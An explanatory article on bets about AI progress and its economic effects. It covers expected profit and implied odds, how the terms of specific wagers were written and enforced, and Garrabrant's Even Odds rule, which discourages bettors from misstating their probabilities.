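# Bets on AI timing and outcomes: fair terms, payment and enforcement

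## Why bets about AI need special terms

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes bet money on who is right. Two people write down a claim, for instance that a machine will pass a certain test by a certain year, and agree that whoever is wrong will pay. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and campaigners have made such bets since at least 2002. Some bets are about when AI will reach a given level of ability, others are about its effect on the economy, and a few are about whether it will kill everyone.

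In most everyday bets, the parties settle within hours or months, both can pay, and the money is worth the same whoever wins. A bet on AI may have none of these features, so the parties have to write terms that make up for what is missing.

### Odds and expected profit

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that some event will happen by the end of 2033, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. They bet at odds of 4:1, with a stake of $400 from Ben and $100 from Ann. A stake is what a party loses if the bet goes against them, and the odds are the ratio of the two stakes. If the event happens by the end of 2033, Ben pays Ann $400. Otherwise, Ann pays Ben $100.

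Ann's expected profit is the average of her two possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

0.30 × $400 − 0.70 × $100 = $120 − $70 = $50

Ben does the same sum with his own probabilities:

0.90 × $100 − 0.10 × $400 = $90 − $40 = $50

Both bettors expect to gain only because they assign the event different probabilities, since one will lose exactly what the other wins. At 4:1 odds against the event, someone who put its chance at 20% would expect to break even on either side of the bet, so 20% is the implied probability. In general, odds of k:1 against an event imply a probability of 1/(k + 1).

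Any implied probability between Ben's 10% and Ann's 30% gives both an expected profit. This interval is their range of agreement, equivalent to odds from 9:1 down to 7:3. At 2:1, the implied probability is 33%, so Ann would expect to lose $10 on her $100 stake and should decline. Her break-even probability is the chance of the event at which she is indifferent between taking a bet and declining it. At 4:1, it is 20% if a dollar is worth as much to her whether or not the event happens.

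These odds and the implied probability match those in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms of a real wager on the US economy between the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others. A written bet also needs a resolution criterion, which is the test for deciding who has won, and often an adjudicator, the person or body that applies it.

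### Why people bet

Bettors most often say they bet to test conviction. The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the standard defence of this motive in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), after the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet and his newspaper rebuked him. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs people more if they do not believe what they say, so willingness to bet is evidence of honest belief. He added that a forecaster who trusts his own probability should accept either side of a modest bet at the odds that probability implies, and a coin toss could pick the side.

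The economist Bryan Caplan has urged people to bet since long before the bets were about AI. When someone asked on Twitter in 2013 why betting enthusiasts did not bet more, he replied that getting people who are wrong to bet was like pulling teeth (Econlib 2013). In *Some points on betting*, Dourado counts a bettor's pride, and even Caplan's glee, among the rewards of betting.

A simpler reason to bet is profit. Vasco Grilo thought the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade was about one in ten million, and he wanted more money to give to animal welfare. He explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) that he looked for somebody very worried about AI to bet against.

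A bet can also be a hedge, which pays if an outcome that would hurt the bettor occurs. A translator who fears losing her work to AI might bet on rapid AI progress for the same reason she insures her flat.

Greg Colbourn, who took the other side of Grilo's bet, had a different aim. He supports PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and said in the discussion under Grilo's post that his major motivation was signalling. He would count it as a win if the attention led one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. Some readers objected that a loan would have raised the same money more cheaply, and that betting for publicity makes it harder to infer a bettor's beliefs from the bet. Colbourn answered that he could not get a bank loan and did not expect to lose financially. The objection about publicity still counts against Tabarrok's defence. If a bettor also gains publicity,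 the odds he accepts depend on both his belief and how much he values the publicity, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

### The challenge to people who fear AI

Caplan and Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author at the blog Marginal Revolution, have both applied the test of conviction to people who think AI may destroy humanity. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. He argues that they would obviously borrow heavily if they took their own view seriously.

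Cowen's version uses the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells people worried about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. These are rights to sell at a fixed price well below today's, so they are cheap and pay only in a crash. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Chivers thought betting against the market would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed, as he expects, and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that a person can hold shares and buy the puts as well, and that most bad scenarios include a period of visible alarm when the puts would pay off before anyone dies. Because the worriers don't buy the puts, he infers that deep down they do not expect things to go so badly.

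Others objected that there would be no period of alarm, because AI systems would control all infrastructure before anyone noticed. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen found this absurd because the objector has already noticed, and the evidence that convinced him should convince others as it accumulates. He added that even if the end did come suddenly, someone who had bought the puts out of savings would die without having consumed any less.

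This is a good answer to a person who expects a series of worsening accidents, but it is much weaker against Chivers. Matthew Yglesias pointed out in Slow Boring that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish, and some of them recommend options that pay if the market soars. Someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden end can consistently skip the puts. The blog Strange Loop Canon at first doubted this defence but came to accept it. A bet needs a defined result and some idea of the path to it, so a person who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on. A trader who bets on a crash can also run out of money while waiting for it.

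The two challenges also call for different behavior. Caplan expects a sincere pessimist to borrow and spend, while Cowen expects the same person to keep paying for options that are useful only if there is a future in which to spend the proceeds. Cowen's point about consumption holds only for money the buyer would otherwise have saved, and by Caplan's reasoning a pessimist should have little of that.

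People don't usually reorder their finances around a belief, even a firm one. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a fatal diagnosis has only moderate effects on how people spend, save and give, medical costs aside. The post puts more weight on social pressure, because a campaigner who empties his pension for a farewell tour will find it harder to persuade a minister. One reader of the post argued that even someone who sees a 95% chance that everything ends has reason to save for retirement, because savings only matter in the other 5% of cases. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence of what a person believes.

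Sceptics have challenged believers in fast progress too. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet after he commented on the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the flexibility of human thought. Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of the following year. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he then challenged Musk again, and that an investor offered to raise the sum.

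Long before Caplan and Cowen issued their challenges, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dismissed bets on human extinction. In a footnote to *Existential Risks* (2002), he suggested that market betting odds could help to illustrate what he meant by the best current estimate of a probability, but he wrote that "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", because even the winner could never collect. This is correct for an ordinary bet, in which the loser pays after the result. It does not apply to a bet in which money changes hands first, as in the one Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arranged in 2017.

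### Three difficulties

**Duration.** Money set aside for a bet cannot earn a return elsewhere. Grilo used 5% a year after inflation as the return on global stocks from 1900 to 2022. Suppose Ann and Ben had to hand over their stakes at the start, for seven years, to someone who compensated them for inflation but paid no other interest. At 5% a year, Ann would forgo about $41 and Ben about $163. Each expects a profit of $50 from the bet, so Ben would do better to decline it.

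Before a bet is settled, a party may also die, a statistical series may end, or the technology may develop in a way that makes the agreed test seem irrelevant. A bettor can also be right about the direction but wrong about the date. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. The economy booms instead and the collapse comes in 2032, so he loses the bet and still suffers the catastrophe.

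**The value of money.** Ann's calculation assumed that a dollar is worth as much to her if the event happens as if it does not. Suppose the event is an AI-driven boom that would make her rich whether or not she bets, so each dollar she wins matters half as much to her. Her expected profit becomes 0.30 × $400 × 0.5 − 0.70 × $100, a loss of $10. Her break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%, so she should now refuse the bet, even though she still thinks the event is 30% likely.

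The adjustment can also go the other way. If the event would make Ann lose her job, and a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her, she breaks even at 11%. Because of these adjustments, nobody can infer a person's beliefs directly from the odds they accept, and two people with quite different forecasts may fail to find odds that suit both.

**Payment.** The chance that the loser cannot or will not pay is called counterparty risk. It exists in any private bet, but in a bet on AI it can depend on the event in dispute, since a shock large enough to decide the bet may also ruin the person who has to pay. A pessimist may also be unwilling to pay, and this risk is greater the more sincerely he expects extinction. A commenter under Grilo's post was wary of such bets because someone who expects extinction within four years might rationally spend the money now and worry about his reputation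 only if the world survived.

### Where each difficulty matters most

In bets on a date or a milestone, duration usually causes the most trouble. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor disagreed over whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they intended for the first wager run by the Long Now Foundation, the organization behind the charitable betting site Long Bets. Those rules have to make sense for 27 years. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose a much shorter period for their bet on whether AI could do a list of tasks. The value of money matters less in these bets, because a machine can pass a test without changing anyone's finances.

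The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would stay roughly normal. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his reason for betting on economic effects, which is that unemployment and output can be measured, whereas people can argue endlessly about what counts as AGI. But an event that changes unemployment or output enough to settle such a bet will often also change what the winnings are worth.

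The growth bet of August 2026 has this problem. Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), judged that neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll. But the 20% in that bet is a clean measure of opinion only if money would be worth about as much to the bettors after explosive growth as without it. The bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* is more awkward. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but has not decided whether for good or ill, so his winnings might reach him when he hardly needs them or when he needs them badly.

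In a bet on extinction, the optimist, who expects survival, has to pay first, because money would be useless to the pessimist, who thinks extinction likely, after the event. The optimist then has to trust the pessimist to repay him. Caplan (2017) announced his bet with Yudkowsky as a way to bridge their disagreement and advance knowledge. Grilo and Colbourn made a similar bet in 2024, as did Caplan and Colbourn in 2026. In each case the optimist had paid by the time he announced the bet, and he has carried the risk of non-payment since.

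## Choosing the claim and writing the resolution criterion

Before two people can discuss odds, they have to agree on what would prove one of them wrong, and bets on AI often fail at this stage. The researcher Jan Kulveit claimed in an online discussion that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would be worth billions of dollars to a company racing to build AGI. Grilo doubted this and offered to bet $10,000 that the AI company Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for one. Kulveit first proposed a test that depended on a leading AI company asking Yudkowsky and Soares's institute for technical help. Grilo thought this so unlikely that a bet on it would have very little value. Kulveit then suggested that the three smartest AIs of 2035 should read what he and Grilo had written about AI in 2026 and judge who had been more confused. The panel would produce a verdict, but nobody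 knows today what standard it would apply.

Most bettors choose between a direct claim and a proxy. A direct claim states what they disagree about, for example that an AI can do any task better than the best human. A proxy is something easier to measure that should change with it, such as unemployment. Bettors who use a direct claim may end up disputing its wording when payment is due. They will usually know who won a bet on a proxy, but the winner may have been wrong about AI. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), one bettor called his own criteria, which use company revenues, "rather indirect" for capturing his view.

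### Test scores, jobs and official statistics

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A bet on one, like the bet Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered on a list of benchmarks, can settle on the day someone publishes a score. The terms must still specify which version of the test counts, who runs it and how much computing the model may use. A bigger weakness is that a system may pass the test without having the ability the test stands for. In the comments on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), one reader criticized a well-known definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus because he believed a system that was clearly not a general intelligence could meet every condition.

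The automation of a named job is closer to what most people care about, but "automated" can mean that AI is able to do the work or that employers have stopped paying people to do it, and years may pass between the two. Counting jobs removes the ambiguity. DeBoer's offer to Alexander uses the occupational categories of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). One of his conditions for winning is that no single category loses half its jobs by 14 February 2029.

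zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition he listed except this one, because some categories are so small that one of them could easily halve. The probabilities in Mantic's *Will the US economy still be normal* fit that worry. They give deBoer's condition a 71% chance of holding. A second condition pools software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, and allows their combined employment to fall by up to 45%. It gets 85%.

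Official statistics suit long bets because a public agency keeps publishing them and neither bettor controls them. However, many things besides AI affect them. DeBoer set his unemployment limit at 18%, partly because the pandemic had pushed the rate to about 15%. The high limit protects him from another shock of that size, but it also makes the condition less informative, because unemployment could triple from its 2024 level of 4% and he would still meet it.

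### The growth bet, clause by clause

Moll proposed his bet on the social network X on 14 August 2026, and the parties agreed the terms over the next two days. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person grows fast enough by the end of 2033; otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* divides the wager into three bets at 4:1. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

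The loser in each pair pays the winner directly, and nobody sets money aside. All sums rise with consumer prices from August 2026. Four of the five would receive cash. If MacAskill wins, Moll will instead send the $40,000 to a charity "he chooses" that works on AI safety or other existential risks. It is unclear whether "he" means MacAskill or Moll.

The measure is real gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything the country produces, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. If y is that figure and Q is any quarter up to the last one of 2033, the fast-growth side wins if

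y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the highest y in any quarter up to Q − 4

where Q − 4 is the same quarter one year earlier.

This is a very high threshold. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published three scenarios for the economy, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. MacAskill would lose in that scenario. He might lose even in the extreme one, because its 15.4% is growth in total output. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, output per person would grow by 14.8%.

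The test also applies to each year separately. Growth of 14% in every year from 2028 to 2033 would more than double output per person, but the fast-growth side would still lose. A second condition on total growth over several years would have covered this case.

The terms name the exact series, A939RX, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter. Otherwise, the loser could look for a more favorable measure, such as total output instead of output per person. The terms also specify the price index used to convert current dollars into real ones, so that 15% inflation is not counted as 15% growth.

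Moll posted the rule about the earlier peak on 15 August. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a recession and recovers to 102 a year later. It has grown by 16% in that year but is only 2% above its earlier peak. Under Moll's rule, only the 2% counts. This makes it harder for MacAskill to win if a real AI boom follows a slump, because output would have to grow by 31% in a year to get from 88 to 115, which is 15% above the earlier peak.

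MacAskill posted the humans-only rule on the same day. If statisticians ever counted AI systems as part of the population, a boom that created a billion of them could make output per person collapse. The rule prevents this, but it does not specify a source for the human population figure if the BEA's own series stops using that figure.

The BEA publishes several estimates for each quarter as more data arrive. The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, unless the growth figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%. In that case, the parties use the third estimate, so a small error in early data is less likely to decide who gets $240,000. Anthropic's extreme scenario, after the population adjustment, would fall within this range.

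Once the bet has settled, later revisions do not reopen it. The winner therefore never has to return the money years later, but the rule treats the two sides differently. Suppose a revision in 2032 lifts growth for a quarter of 2030 from 13% to 16%. The fast-growth side wins, because "any BEA release" includes revisions. If the BEA later cuts the figure back to 13%, Moll and Ho get nothing back. At the end of the bet, the rule helps Moll and Ho instead. They win when the BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, unless that estimate is a close call, and an upward revision after that does not change the result.

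If the parties dispute the result or the BEA abandons the series, the terms call for a neutral arbiter whom the parties will choose later. This is the largest gap in the document. People who already disagree about who won, with up to $100,000 at stake in a pair, would have to agree on a judge, and the terms provide no fallback if they cannot. The terms also don't specify what question the arbiter should decide. If the BEA series ended in 2031, the arbiter could apply the 15% rule strictly to the closest substitute or ask whether growth had been explosive in the ordinary sense, and the two methods might produce different winners. The parties could easily have named an arbiter and a substitute series in August.

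The title mentions AI, but no clause requires AI to have caused the growth. This is probably wise, because very few other things could raise output per person 15% above its earlier peak within a year, and no statistic could settle an argument about the cause. The AI researcher Paul Christiano once suggested such a clause to Yudkowsky for a possible bet on growth. Both of them would have had to feel that the growth came from automation and not, say, recovery from a pandemic. That can work between people who trust each other, but it lets the loser block the result by denying that automation caused the growth.

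### Would rapid progress show up in GDP?

Moll has defended his side of the bet since August. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think explosive growth requires several conditions to hold at once, including that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy and that people keep spending heavily on whatever it makes cheap.

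Moll could therefore be right about growth even if MacAskill's side is right about the technology. The bet is a good test of whether capable AI quickly makes the economy grow, but a win for Moll in 2034 would be poor evidence that the technology had fallen short of expectations.

The condition about spending follows from the way statisticians calculate growth. As Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains for real consumption, a close relative of real GDP, growth is an average weighted by spending:

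g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of total spending. If AI triples the output of a service in a year but the service is only 3% of spending, it adds 6 percentage points to growth. If half of all spending goes to goods whose output does not grow, the output of the other half has to grow by 30% to bring the average to 15%.

Trammell adds that a new good can make people better off without raising measured growth, if its quantity grows no faster than the average. He concludes that with self-replicating, general-purpose robots, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports a similar worry from the economist Michael Spence, that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may not capture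 all the benefits of AI, although Moll stands to gain from this flaw.

An earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023), dealt with part of the problem by adding a second measure. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Robots that built factories very quickly would probably need a lot of energy even if GDP missed much of their output. But the energy test also gives Barnett another way to win for reasons unrelated to AI. When Caplan made his own bet with Barnett, they kept only the output test. A reader of Caplan's later bet with Karnofsky asked whether very low prices might hide AI's output, and someone replying under Bet On It's post pointed out that the bet uses real output. That removes the direct effect of falling prices, but the spending shares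 in Trammell's formula remain.

Despite these flaws, a fixed number can settle a disagreement that further debate may not, because people who cannot persuade each other can still agree on which table to look up in 2034. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded people for understanding the other side. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median AI expert began at 25% and stayed there, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record, went from 5% to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

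### Letting a forecasting site decide

Bettors can use an existing definition instead of writing their own. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, resolves each question according to published criteria. In January 2025, Grilo offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on the site's question about superintelligent AI. He would pay if the question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028. If it did not resolve by that deadline, the other side would pay him in January 2029.

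The definition is very direct. The AI has to do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field, from preparing food and playing professional sport to making Nobel-worthy discoveries. It is allowed to design other systems to do some of these tasks.

One critic objected that these terms test much more than the arrival of superintelligence. Metaculus might close before 2029, perhaps because of gambling laws, or it might remove or rewrite the question. Superintelligence might also arrive in 2027 but operate unnoticed until 2030. The side with short timelines would then lose despite being right about AI, since Grilo wins whenever the question stays open. Grilo answered that a change in Metaculus's criteria would not obviously favor either side, and offered to cancel the bet in that case unless both wanted to continue. His offer covers a rewritten question,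 but not the site closing or superintelligence being recognized late.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Grilo gave the example of a bettor who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving in time, expects an 80% chance of payment if it does, and is certain to pay if it does not. As a fraction of the $10,000 stake, her expected profit is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

Suppose she also sees a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in time but the question does not resolve by the deadline. In those cases she has to pay even though she was right:

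0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.384 − 0.52 = −0.136

An expected gain of 8% has become a loss of about 14%. The gain disappears once the chance that a decision would be missing or late if superintelligence arrived exceeds about 7%.

Another reader noticed that a dispute about "weak" AGI could stop the question from resolving cleanly, because the question is how much time will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. Grilo said that no money would change hands if Metaculus declared the result ambiguous. But under his written terms, he would win if Metaculus left the question open.

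Grilo had tried without success to get several prominent people who worry about AI to take the bet, and he thought people probably declined because they did not really believe in short timelines. The terms alone are enough to explain why they declined. A fairer version would cancel the bet if the site or the question disappeared, and allow a year or two after 2028 for Metaculus to decide whether superintelligence had arrived before the deadline.

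### Unemployment as a proxy

Grilo's next bet used a much simpler test. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he offered to bet against short timelines or large unemployment. The superforecaster David Manheim replied that he would certainly bet on higher US unemployment by 2027, "in part due to AI automation". They agreed terms on 19 May 2025, and Grilo (2025) later published them in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*. If the average of the monthly US unemployment rates for 2027 is above 8%, Grilo will give $2,000 to an organization that Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. At these odds, Manheim breaks even if the chance of an average above 8% is one in three.

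The number is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of the disagreement about AI. Manheim took the bet partly because his timelines had shortened, but also because he was pessimistic about US economic policy and saw a growing risk of recession. He reasoned that AI companies would either keep improving, which would probably displace workers, or falter and bring down the stock market. He could therefore win because AI succeeded or because it failed. Traders on Kalshi, a US exchange for betting on events, later put the chance of a recession in 2027 at 45%, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*.

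Rapid progress in AI might also leave unemployment low. In a comment on the bet, Thomas Kwa said he would take Grilo's side. He argued that AGI would create an economic upswing in which many displaced workers could find new jobs, that robots would not be good enough by 2027, and that AI companies could afford to keep employees whose work was no longer worth their pay. He thought 2029 might be different. Anthropic's extreme scenario has 12% unemployment, as the Bennett School of Public Policy notes, and that would easily pass Manheim's threshold. But AI does nearly all knowledge work in that scenario, and Manheim would win only if the jobs were lost by 2027.

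An observer might learn little from the bet's outcome, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she gives very rapid AI progress by 2027 a 20% chance. She thinks unemployment has a 30% chance of averaging more than 8% with such progress and an 8% chance without it. If Manheim wins, she should raise her 20% to 48%, because cases with rapid AI progress make up 0.06 of the 0.124 total probability of high unemployment. If Grilo wins, which she considers far more likely, she should lower it only to 16%.

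Using a yearly average weakens the link further. If unemployment were 5% for nine months and then jumped to 10% for the last three, the average would be 6.25% and Manheim would lose, even if AI had caused the whole jump. An average protects Grilo from a brief shock, but a test based on the last quarter of 2027 would have given AI more time to affect unemployment.

The terms specify Federal Reserve Economic Data (FRED), a public database, as the source, but not which of its several measures of unemployment to use or what to do if a month is missing. When a reader asked about unreliable data, Grilo replied that the bet would resolve on whatever rate FRED reported, and that he and Manheim had not discussed what to do if it reported none. Manheim later suggested appointing an arbiter or calling off the bet if politics stopped the data. Grilo preferred to keep the written rule by default, but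 was happy to follow the suggestion if they both agreed that the data had changed significantly. This exchange took place four months after they made the bet, when neither knew yet which of them a change would help.

### A checklist for the written terms

- Source: name the body that produces the number and the exact series, and save a copy of its definition on the day of the agreement.
- Date: give one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence, so that a slow decision does not count as a failed prediction.
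- Threshold: have each side describe a few futures in which it believes it should win, and check that the number gives the right result in each.
- Close calls: set a band around the threshold, and say which later estimate decides a result inside it and what happens if the figure lands exactly on the line.
- Discontinued data: choose a substitute series or a named adjudicator, and cancel the bet if both are unavailable.
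- Causes that do not count: exclude a recession, a war or an accounting change with a numerical rule where possible, and otherwise name the person who will judge the cause.

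## Setting the odds between two people who disagree

Two people who have agreed on a claim still need a price. Suppose for now that a dollar is worth the same to both of them in every outcome and that the loser always pays. Alice gives an event an 80% chance, Bob gives it 40%, and between them they put $20 into a pot that the winner takes. If the implied probability is x, Alice puts in 20x dollars and Bob puts in the rest. Their expected profits are

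Alice: 20 × (0.8 − x)

Bob: 20 × (x − 0.4)

Both expected gains are positive throughout the range of agreement, between 40% and 80%, and they always add up to $8. At 75%, she expects $1 and he expects $7. Setting fair odds means deciding how to divide the $8.

Most people who have thought about it divide the profit equally, which puts the price at the midpoint, 60%. A commenter under the forum question *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* objected that any price inside the range is fair in the sense that both sides prefer the bet to no bet. That is true, but the two people still have to pick one number. Because both sides would accept any price in the range, outsiders learn little from the one they pick. The 4:1 odds in the growth bet show only that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below.

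Many people insist on even money, so they never get as far as dividing the profit. A post at Econlib about the 2008 US election asked why people who say they are sure of a result still insist on 1:1. They may be bargaining, they may think only even bets are fair, or the prospect of losing money may have made them admit how little they know. Even money falls inside the range for Alice and Bob but outside it for Ann and Ben, who would therefore not bet if either insisted on it.

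### Why splitting the difference invites lying

If Alice and Bob simply average the probabilities they announce, each has a reason to announce a false one. Suppose Bob speaks first and says 40%. Alice believes 80% but says 50%. The price drops from 60% to 45%, so she stakes $9 against his $11. By her real belief, her expected profit is now

0.8 × $11 − 0.2 × $9 = $7

and Bob is left with $1. He still expects to gain, so he has no reason to walk away or to suspect anything. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* (2025) has a similar example about tomorrow's rain, in which a bettor raises his expected profit from $1.43 to $2.80 by saying 65% when he believes 80%.

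If both try this, they may end up with no bet at all. If Alice says 50% and Bob says 70%, they will seem to disagree in the opposite direction, and neither will want the bet those numbers imply.

Letting one person name the odds and the other choose a side doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob has no idea what Alice believes, the only safe price for him is his own 40%, at which he expects to break even and all the expected profit goes to Alice. Traders protect themselves by quoting two prices, for instance buying at 35% and selling at 45%. Alice would then buy from Bob at 45%, which gives him a small expected profit but still leaves most of it to her.

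### The Even Odds rule

In *Even Odds* (2014), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule that discourages bettors from lying about their probabilities. It sets the price at the midpoint of the two stated probabilities and makes the size of the bet depend on them too, so that a lie which improves the price also shrinks the bet.

The rule follows from the older idea of a scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The most familiar strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, or Brier score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the version 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is lower the further the reported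 probability is from the outcome.

Say Alice believes p but reports r. Her expected fine is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero if she is honest and grows with the square of the size of the lie.

To turn this into a bet, let Alice and Bob pay their fines to each other, multiplied by an amount d that they fix in advance. Alice gives the event the probability p. Bob gives its failure the probability q, so he gives the event 1 − q. If the event happens, Alice was off by 1 − p and Bob by q, and after the two fines cancel, Bob owes the difference. If it fails, Alice was off by p and Bob by 1 − q, and Alice owes the difference. Their stakes are therefore

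Alice: d(p² − (1 − q)²)

Bob: d(q² − (1 − p)²)

as long as p + q is more than 1, which just means that Alice thinks the event likelier than Bob does. Neither can ever lose more than d. What Alice receives from Bob depends on his report and not on hers, so the only thing she controls is her own fine, and she keeps that lowest by telling the truth.

Garrabrant started instead from two requirements, that both people expect the same profit and that neither can gain by misreporting. He wrote the second as a differential equation and found that these formulas solve it, with d as the one free constant. Other proper scoring rules also reward honest reporting, but they generally don't give both sides the same expected profit. The quadratic rule does because its penalty for an error of a given size is the same in both directions.

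With p = 0.8, q = 0.6 and d = $25, the stakes are

Alice: 25 × (0.64 − 0.16) = $12

Bob: 25 × (0.36 − 0.04) = $8

The implied probability is 12/20, or 60%. Alice expects 0.8 × $8 − 0.2 × $12 = $4, and Bob expects 0.6 × $12 − 0.4 × $8 = $4. If Bob is honest and Alice's real belief is 80%, here is what happens as she varies her answer:

| Alice says | Alice stakes | Bob stakes | Implied probability | Alice's expected profit |
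|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.25 | $2.75 | 45% | $1.75 |
| 60% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $3.00 |
| 70% | $8.25 | $6.75 | 55% | $3.75 |
| 80% | $12.00 | $8.00 | 60% | $4.00 |
| 90% | $16.25 | $8.75 | 65% | $3.75 |
| 100% | $21.00 | $9.00 | 70% | $3.00 |

By saying 50% she still gets the better price of 45%, but on a pot of $5 instead of $20.

The midpoint is no accident of these numbers. Each stake factors into two parts:

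Alice: d(p + q − 1)(p + 1 − q)

Bob: d(p + q − 1)(q + 1 − p)

The common factor, p + q − 1, is the gap between their beliefs, here 0.4. The two stakes add up to a pot of 2d times the gap. Alice contributes (p + 1 − q)/2 of the pot, a fraction halfway between her probability for the event and Bob's. Each side expects a profit of d times the square of the gap. If Alice and Bob were 20 points apart instead of 40, the pot would fall by half to $10 and each would expect a profit of only $1.

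A row of small bets leads to the same stakes, and perhaps makes it easier to see why both people do best by stating their true probabilities. One 50-cent bet is offered at every whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Alice takes the event's side wherever the price is below her 80%, Bob takes the other side wherever it is above his 40%, and only the bets both want go ahead. They end up with about 40 bets at an average price of 60%, or roughly $20 in all. If Alice says 70%, she misses the bets priced between 70% and 80%, which she expected to make money on, and if she says 90%, she takes on bets priced above 80%, which she expects to lose money on. As the steps get finer, the result converges to Garrabrant's formula, since adding up 2dx over all prices x from 1 − q to p gives d(p² − (1 − q)²).

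### Small pots and other limits

People who try the rule mostly complain that the bets are too small. One reader who had used it in a betting thread reported in the comments on *Even Odds* that two prominent users refused to use it again for this reason. The reader then changed the scale so that the maximum each person named was the most they could lose at the probability they had stated. This makes the bets bigger, but it gives people a reason to lie again, because the scale now depends on the probability they state. Suppose Alice believes 80%, her limit is $25, and Bob's limit is too high to affect the bet. Her expected gain is $6.25 if she says 80% and $7.65 if she says 70%.

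*Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* suggests a safer repair: multiplying the sum you would normally like to win or lose by four and using the result as d in every bet. The post also explains why d has to be chosen first. Suppose Alice says 50%, sees stakes of $2.25 and $2.75, calls them ridiculous and proposes quadrupling them. Bob agrees, since he expects to profit at any size. The stakes become $9 and $11, and Alice gets the $7 she could have had by lying under the naive method.

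It is easy to compare bets by their odds and overlook the size of the stakes. In the post's poll, 34 people were asked which of two bets was better for someone who gives an event an 80% chance, one risking $3 for every $2 they could win or one risking $3 for every $1. More than half chose the first, and only five said it depended on the amounts. The second bet has the higher expected profit if its stake is more than five times as large.

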